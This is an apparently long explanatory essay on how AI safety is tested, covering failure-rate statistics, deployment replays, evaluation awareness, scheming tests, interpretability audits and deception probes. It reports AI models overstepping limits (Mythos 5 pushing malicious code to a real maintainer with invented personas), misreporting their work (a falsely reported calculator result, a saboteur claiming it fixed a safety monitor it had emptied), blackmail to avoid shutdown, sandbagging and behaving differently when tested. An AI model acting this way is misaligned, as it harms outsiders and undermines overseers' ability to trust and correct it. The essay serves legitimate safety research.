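The rule of three works only if every trial adds new information. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and uses software to reword each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the 10,000 trials give no more information than 100 would, and a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above 3 percent.

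Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing whenever it hears that word, and then explain bomb-making to a child who leaves it out. They argue that safety tests work for cars because physics connects the test to other cases, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. Deep learning has no such theory, so they conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. That conclusion is too strong, because a random sample of real requests supports an estimate for similar requests without any theory of how the model works, much as an opinion poll does without a theory of voters. Their argument is much stronger when testers write the questions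 themselves, or when people start using the model in new ways.

Some users also look for failures, and they can repeat their requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1 percent to 27 percent. Rewording a request, even innocently, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

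A failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore matters more for some harms than for others. A patient who asks about a dose once has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a wrong answer, but someone who wants a forbidden answer and can ask 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting it.

### Forecasting rare failures

Repeated sampling also gives testers more information than a pass or fail. Two questions may both get safe answers on the first try, even if the chance of a harmful answer is 1 percent for one and one in a billion for the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p of a harmful answer to each test question and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit a line to the ten riskiest questions in a small test and extend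 it to predict how risky theworst question in a much larger set will be.

Researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to add safeguards, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a legal limit. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, while real services handle billions. The researchers also assumed that questions asked after release would resemble those in the test, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

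Angell and colleagues use a different method, importance sampling. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, collect the copy's answers, and then correct for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the real model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers of a commercial system would need the developer's cooperation.

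Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid that requirement by estimating a rare event's probability in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those an extreme one, the extreme answer has a probability of one in 1,000, and the tester never has to wait for a one-in-1,000 event. They applied this to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 trials. But they measured only wasteful behaviour, such as endless or repetitive answers, and used prompts generated by a formula. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use, so a regulator could use them to compare models but not to predict how often users will meet the problem.

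### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a more direct way to make a test resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take random conversations that users had with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving users about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast for real use. After release, the same grader scores real conversations, so anyone with the data can check how accurate the forecast was.

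The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. In 13 cases, the real rate of banned content rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they caused trouble before. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

However, the replays failed to beat the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the replays would do better. The replays were closer for only 11 of the 20 categories and no more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least 1.5-fold, they were closer for 8. A regulator most needs to know about those categories, but nobody can identify them in advance.

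The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Under a legal limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and exceeded the limit in use. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which they think engineers can fix.

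Better engineering won't let a test reliably find failures that are too rare for its sample size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of containing it, but a service with a billion conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day. When they searched about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, they could reliably detect only behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000.

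Only the developer has recent conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested whether outside auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64 percent of the time. An independent auditor could therefore make a rough estimate today, and a better one if a law gave auditors access to recent conversations.

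Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones. When the second model lacked those aids, the third mistook simulated sessions for real ones only 12 percent of the time.

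Few companies will have such complete records. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more ordinary version for customer-service agents. The simulation ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls before any customer encountered them. By the rule of three, 100 clean conversations would rule out only failure rates above 3 percent. The simulation replaced every tool that could change a record with a stand-in, so it could show that an agent had asked for a refund, but not what the company's real payment system would have done.

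## What if a model behaves differently when tested?

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves in use as it did in the test. If it doesn't, extra trials only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests, but a capable AI model might come to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

### The concealment argument

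The argument that behavioural tests cannot prove the absence of a hidden aim has four premises:

1. A behavioural test records only what a model does during the test.
2. A model could have an aim that its developers did not intend and would remove if they found it.
3. Such a model could tell when it was in a test.
4. During the test, it could behave exactly as a model without the aim would.

If all four hold, a clean record fits both kinds of model equally well, so the record cannot show which kind the testers have.

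A behavioural test, by definition, records only behaviour. A model could develop a hidden aim because training rewards outputs, so two models that give the same approved answers earn the same reward even if their aims differ. How likely this is remains in dispute. The argument doesn't settle that question, and shows only that a clean test result can't settle it either.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the quality of the concealment. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model without one would pass every test. Let c be the chance that a model with the aim passes too. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden aim is

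0.1c / (0.1c + 0.9)

If concealment always works, c is 1 and the answer is still 10 percent, so the regulator has learned nothing. If it works half the time, the answer falls to about 5 percent. A model that failed to hide its behavior in one test out of 100 would have a 37 percent chance of passing 100 tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000. Repeated testing therefore helps only if the model's concealment sometimes fails.

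The argument applies only when a test finds no misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in a test, that is evidence against the model, even if people disagree about why it misbehaved.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, uses fine-tuning to explain why tests of capability are harder to fool than tests of propensity.

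Suppose testers want to know whether a model has knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. They write multiple-choice questions, split them at random, train the model on one half and test it on the other. Before this training, a model could hide its knowledge by picking wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The training pushes the model towards right answers, so it should remove any habit of giving wrong ones. To keep failing on purpose, the model would have to influence how training changes it, which Hubinger calls gradient hacking. He thinks this requires such detailed knowledge of the model's own workings that testers can probably trust the method until models are well beyond human ability. He makes an exception for a model that can edit its own weights or store commitments in a database.

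Some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate, although they can recognise success. Testers can then let the model try repeatedly and reward the successes. This is less reliable because there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Starting with some weaker human examples helps, if people can produce them.

Fine-tuning can't make a test of propensity reliable, because it changes the tendency that the testers want to measure. If they train a model to copy itself to other computers and it then does so, they learn that it can, but not whether it would have without that training. They have to test the model as it is, but a model that recognises the test can change its behaviour to influence the result. The testers therefore need some other reason to believe that it isn't gaming the test. Hubinger concludes that regulators probably shouldn't entrench such tests in law.

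A fine-tuned capability test also has limits. It covers only the tasks that the testers thought of, and an outside tester can't run one unless the developer lets it train the model. A law that relies on capability evidence should guarantee that access. The bigger problem is that, as models improve, these tests will eventually stop showing that they lack dangerous capabilities. In 2023, Hubinger could say that most models were not capable of causing a catastrophe even if they tried, but that is less reassuring now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos are skilled hackers. Once a model has a dangerous capability, the case for releasing it has to rest on its propensities or on the safeguards around it. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes tests for misalignment as still nascent.

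### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest way to test a model's propensities is to describe a situation and ask how it would act. In one widely used benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to a potentially lethal substance and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are weak evidence of how agents behave. They point out that the method assumes both that a model's answers match what it does once software has connected it to tools, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to the rest. Evaluation awareness threatens the second assumption.

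They illustrate the problem with a model that faces retirement. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short paragraph saying that a successor will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it will. In the agent version, the same news is in one cheerful email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office jokes. Nobody mentions copying or offers a choice. The agent would have to notice the email, work out what it means and find the means to act, over many steps. A model might refuse in the questionnaire and then, as an agent, either copy itself or never think of doing so.

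Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young admit that their evidence is preliminary and that whether answers match actions is an open empirical question. They also say that nearly all useful safety assessments are currently behavioural, so their argument supports testing agents in action rather than abandoning behavioural tests. Later in 2026, UK AISI measured a gap of this kind, though in a very unusual setting.

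### Do models notice, and does it matter?

Models can recognise some tests from memory, because published benchmark questions often end up in their training data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes remembering a test from using context to infer that someone is checking a particular skill. Using new questions prevents only recognition from memory.

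*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether the internal activity of six models differs between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each model's activity as it read both kinds of prompt. Given a random test prompt and a random ordinary one, the probe at each model's best layer would rank them correctly more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the activity contains information about which kind of prompt the model is reading, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be relying partly on differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

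To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to add or remove that awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several attempts, which had differing results. Schoen and colleagues added remarks about being in a test to models' written reasoning, or deleted them, and the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits with open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem steered models' awareness of testing directly, and the effect on safety varied in size and direction between models. No single correction, such as doubling every failure rate found in a test, would suit all models.

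Whether a model behaves better or worse when tested may depend on what it thinks the test is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is checking its behaviour, or badly because it has detected a simulation without consequences. Testers mostly worry about the first possibility. When UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 chances to sabotage safety research, neither did so spontaneously, but the institute could not rule out that they had recognised the evaluation. Its testers encountered the second possibility in July 2026.

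### An attack on a real programmer

UK AISI tested the hacking skills of seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks, where each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. To see what the models could do at their best, the testers gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs.

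In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the target is likely to download. It submitted a malicious code change to a GitHub project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer caught the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

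In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". An obvious explanation is that it took them for characters in the exercise and would have stopped if it had known they were real.

### Telling the model that its target is real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the run. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while a simulator with no internet access imitated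 the outside world. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but it kept attacking. With all 16 additions, it continued in every trial. Only a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and the model still attacked in three of 25 trials.

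The replay started with the attack already prepared, so the information might have made a difference if the model had received it earlier. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The added information may also have failed to convince the model, which still described the maintainer as simulated in some trials.

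Even so, the replay weakens the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They found 15 types of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, and all supported the view that he was simulated. The most common was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant suggested a planted character, although many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the date, 2026, was suspicious. Reasoning like this can also make a model harder to monitor, because it describes a harmful act as harmless. The researchers suggest that rewarding finished tasks in training may produce such reasoning, but they could not check this without access to Anthropic's training data.

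The test here brought out appalling conduct, even though people often assume that models behave best when tested. Evidence that the target was real did not improve that conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take misbehaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. A regulator should be just as sceptical of a developer that dismisses a failed test on those grounds. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol reports that the model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of cases during real internal use.

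The replay also supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. This gap between answers and behavior depends somewhat on the question, and was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, most of these models would have done well on a questionnaire.

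### Lower attack rates with several explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues then used 100 different simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was a fluke. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
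|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |

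If a performance requirement allowed such attacks in at most 1 percent of runs, the last four models would pass, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so its score partly measures capability, and a more skilful model with the same tendencies might fail. Opus 5.5 held back because the attack was wrong or against the rules, which seems a much better reason. But the newer Anthropic models also recognised that they were in a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs.

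The fall from 60 percent to zero could therefore reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training contributed, while UK AISI says it cannot rule out better recognition of tests. The data are consistent with all three possibilities, so it is unsafe to treat the lower rate as a forecast of what Opus 5.5 would do in a real company's network.

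### Are scheming tests contrived?

Other researchers think that scheming evaluations, which test for hidden aims, have made models look worse than they are. In the best-known example, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who was having an affair and planned to shut the AI system down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team built such scenarios by closing off a model's options until the harmful one looked best. If a model tried to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying that he was on a plane.

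In July 2025, UK AISI researchers criticised research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerating its results. They compared it to research in the 1970s, when scientists excited about talking to apes read too much into chimpanzees' signs. David Sacks, then advising President Trump, took the critique as proof that researchers designed such tests to get headlines. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, objected to the word "scheming" because it requires a model to act of its own accord. José Orallo of Cambridge told Transformer that finding one prompt that triggers the behaviour isn't enough, and that the useful questions are how likely the behaviour is, what makes it likelier and what mechanism produces it.

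The researchers reply that they were looking for the worst case and said so. Lynch points out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, objected to being grouped with weaker work. The UK AISI critique itself acknowledged the strong control condition in his study of models that resist retraining. The critics also wrote that they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously.

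Both sides have a point because they are discussing different uses of a test. One case of blackmail, however contrived, refutes the claim that a model would never do it. But that case can't be used to estimate the failure rate for a performance requirement, because the testers searched for a situation that would produce blackmail. Anyone who discounts a failure because the scenario was artificial should also discount a pass in such a scenario as evidence of safety.

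The July 2026 incident answers part of the critique, because UK AISI had set out to measure hacking skill and nobody was steering Mythos 5 towards deceiving a stranger. But the open internet, the missing filters and the faulty instructions made such deception easier, so the rate of nine runs out of 43 applies only to those conditions. The replay also meets several of the critics' demands, since it varied the amount of evidence step by step, repeated each condition 25 times and compared several models. One remaining weakness is that Opus 5 classified all the results, including its own.

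Weak methods would matter more if a law relied on them. If a test blocked a profitable release, the developer would probably challenge the test in court. Apollo Research, which designs scheming evaluations, warned in January 2024 that evaluations could not yet withstand that kind of scrutiny.

### More realistic tests

If models behave differently because tests look like tests, the natural remedy is to make the tests look like real work. OpenAI's replays of past conversations and coding sessions do this fairly well, at least where good records exist. Hubinger doubts that this approach can work indefinitely, because checking that something is real can be much easier than faking it. In an example he borrows from the researcher Paul Christiano, a model could behave well until someone showed it the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The model could check them with one multiplication,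 but today's testers couldn't produce them because nobody is known to have found them.

A model that cautious would also behave well in nearly all real use, so realistic tests would still be useful. They would leave a smaller but more serious risk that the model misbehaves only on the rare occasions when it has overwhelming evidence that the stakes are real. No practical number of ordinary trials would include such an occasion.

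Realistic tests can also be dangerous. UK AISI gave its agents access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it, and a stranger received malicious code as a result. The institute has since tightened its controls. Anthropic had similar trouble when a misconfiguration connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet. A simulated internet is safer but easier for models to recognize. In the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 percent for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason.

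Regulators could instead require developers to report a model's score together with how often the model recognised that it was being tested. Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs without a failure but mentions in 600 of them that it may be in a test. Only the other 400 runs give direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out rises from 0.3 percent to 0.75 percent.

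A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the rate at which the model recognised the test during the task could be almost anywhere between the two figures. Narrowing that range would require evidence of what the model was computing while it worked.

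## What can evidence from inside a model show?

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer of the network rewrites these lists, and the model uses the last version to predict what comes next. Researchers call the numbers activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them. Interpreting them is much harder. A tester who could interpret them reliably would know whether a model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and perhaps whether it was hiding an aim.

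### How the methods work

A linear probe looks for one thing that the researcher has chosen in advance. To build a deception probe, a researcher collects honest and deceptive answers, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation h at a chosen layer. Software then finds weights w and a constant b for which

score = w · h + b

comes out high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. (The dot means multiplying each number in the activation by its own weight and adding up the results.) The researcher often sets the alarm threshold so that about 1 percent of harmless answers exceed it. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little to the cost of running it.

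A working probe shows that the activations differ between the two sets of answers, but not why they differ. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) cites a finding that some deception probes often flag fiction and role-play. The probes may have learned to tell factual writing from creative writing, since that distinction would have separated their training examples fairly well.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a piece of information. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", copies an activation from the Italy run into the same place in the France run, and lets the model continue. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activation affected the answer.

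If replacing an activation doesn't change a model's answer, the researcher may just have made the replacement in the wrong place. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and which Claude models tend to finish with "rabbit". At the line break, they replaced the activation with one that represented a plan to write about a mouse. Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently wrote "mouse", as long as they made the replacement at the layer where earlier researchers had located its planning. The same replacement had no effect on the larger Opus 4.6. But steering, which adds a change to the activation instead of replacing it, worked on Opus 4.6 about half the time, so the plan did matter.

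Probes and patching both need a hypothesis to test. A sparse autoencoder can suggest one. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of "features":

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the activation. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it accordingly, for example "AI governance". The name is a judgement made by a person or another model. The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept that matters.

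Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, translate activations directly into text. They train two copies of the model together. One copy writes a short description z of an activation h, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

error = ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

The more accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation, the more of the activation's content the description must have captured. After training, the descriptions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

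This procedure doesn't require descriptions to be true, and many contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description might name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring over several neighbouring words were more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody has verified answers for claims about what the model was computing, which are the ones an auditor wants. The copy that writes the descriptions is also a capable language model, so it could add its own guesses.

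### Explaining behaviour that testers have already seen

Internal evidence is most convincing when testers already have a strange behaviour to explain. While auditing Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic's testers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. A behavioural test would record the false report but could not show how it came about.

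The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the misreported result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. They checked part of this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91", active since the model first read the sum, contributed more than a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool. Both methods indicate that the model reported its own answer, and together they are better evidence of this than either alone, but the conclusion about intent has less support.

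In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Nobody had planted either fault, so these cases are better evidence about real failures than most experiments are. But in both cases, the researchers already knew where to look from the model's behaviour.

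The same tool gives some evidence of when a model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 percent on a popular programming benchmark and under 1 percent in real conversations. To check the measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and the signs became less common or stayed the same. They also steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, and the signs became more or less common accordingly.

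The researchers counted a run if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen words or word pieces from it mentioned a test, so these percentages do not measure how often the model recognised a test. In a blackmail scenario, this method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the sample mostly missed the relevant passage. A regulator could use the measure to decide which of two tests looks more realistic, but not to decide exactly how many of 1,000 clean runs to discard.

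### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for. To test them under that condition, Anthropic researchers built a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.) They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason. An auditor succeeds by finding the common cause of the odd behaviour.

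Marks and colleagues described the original game for human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had AI agents play it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated it in 2026 with a different agent.

| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Model weights and training data | All three found the objective |
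| One human team | Conversation only | Did not find it |
| One AI agent | Conversation, training data, interpretability tools | Found it in 13% of runs |
| Many AI agents, with their findings pooled | The same | 42% |
| 2026 agent | Conversation and translated activations, no training data | 12–15% |
| 2026 agent | Conversation and other interpretability tools, no training data | Under 3% |

Access to the training data made a large difference and may explain part of the earlier success of interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had helped AI agents win only when researchers trained the autoencoders on data that included the fake Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the autoencoders worked partly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. The 2026 translation tool had no access to those documents, so its successes are better evidence that auditors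 can read an objective from a model's activations, although it failed in at least 85 percent of runs.

It also relied on knowledge that a real auditor would lack. The researchers trained the tool at a layer where earlier work had already located the model's concept of reward-model bias. When they trained it at a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the reward models behind them. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to try several layers, each at considerable expense.

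In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent that could only converse with a model identified the behaviour about 37 percent of the time, with up to ten guesses. Giving the agent tools that wrote many varied prompts raised its success rate above 50 percent, a larger improvement than any tool that read activations produced. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that were easier to audit, although for one group trained to oppose AI regulation, the best such tool raised the success rate from 0 to 88 percent.

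Some tools produced the right evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, but the agent using them still got the wrong answer. It stopped using them too soon, followed false leads, or mistook the planted behaviour for an ordinary quirk. So a tool's accuracy in isolation is weak evidence of what an audit that uses it will find.

### Catching a saboteur that doesn't hide

Anthropic relies on pre-release audits to argue that its models are unlikely to sabotage its research. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested those audits on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who normally helps run the company's audits then had two hours to judge all five models.

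He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, had emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it was fixed. Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but averaging scores over thousands of them hid the evidence.

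In this audit, the auditors examined the models' actions and written reasoning but not their activations, so the result supports careful behavioural auditing rather than interpretability. The researchers had also trained the saboteurs to cause harm but not to avoid detection, and one saboteur wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model that made only subtle, plausible mistakes would be much harder to catch.

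An alignment assessment can miss faults that nobody planted. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and noted minor misaligned behaviours that the company's alignment assessment had missed. It suspected that there might be others. The assessment therefore had gaps that the test on planted saboteurs did not reveal.

### What deception probes detect

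Some impressive results from deception probes have been hard to reproduce. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with 1 percent false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, a study from UK AISI, and found an apparent error in the code, which set the alarm threshold using scores for individual words or word pieces instead of the average score for each answer. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

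Cooney and colleagues then tested detectors on two kinds of lie. They told models to lie about facts the models knew, and they trained 13 models to hold secrets, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and to deny them. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on the instructed lies to 0.52 on the denied secrets. A new probe, which reads the activation as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

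A separate model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but the test was biased in its favour. Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret, because they needed proof that the model was lying. Otherwise, the model may simply have learned to give a false answer without believing that it is false, and a probe that detected no lie would be correct. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of real beliefs in most of the test models that other researchers had released, including those in *AuditBench*. Any test of a lie detector can include only lies that researchers can already identify by some other method, which may exclude the lies that matter most.

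Larger probes trained on more varied examples do better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) collected about 163,000 labelled conversations and trained probes that combine activations from several layers and many words. They tested the probes on eight models with planted goals, seven of them from the UK AISI study. Given one lie and one honest denial, their main probe ranked the lie as more suspicious at least 90 percent of the time for five of the eight models. For a model that underperforms at mathematics, it did so only 63 percent of the time.

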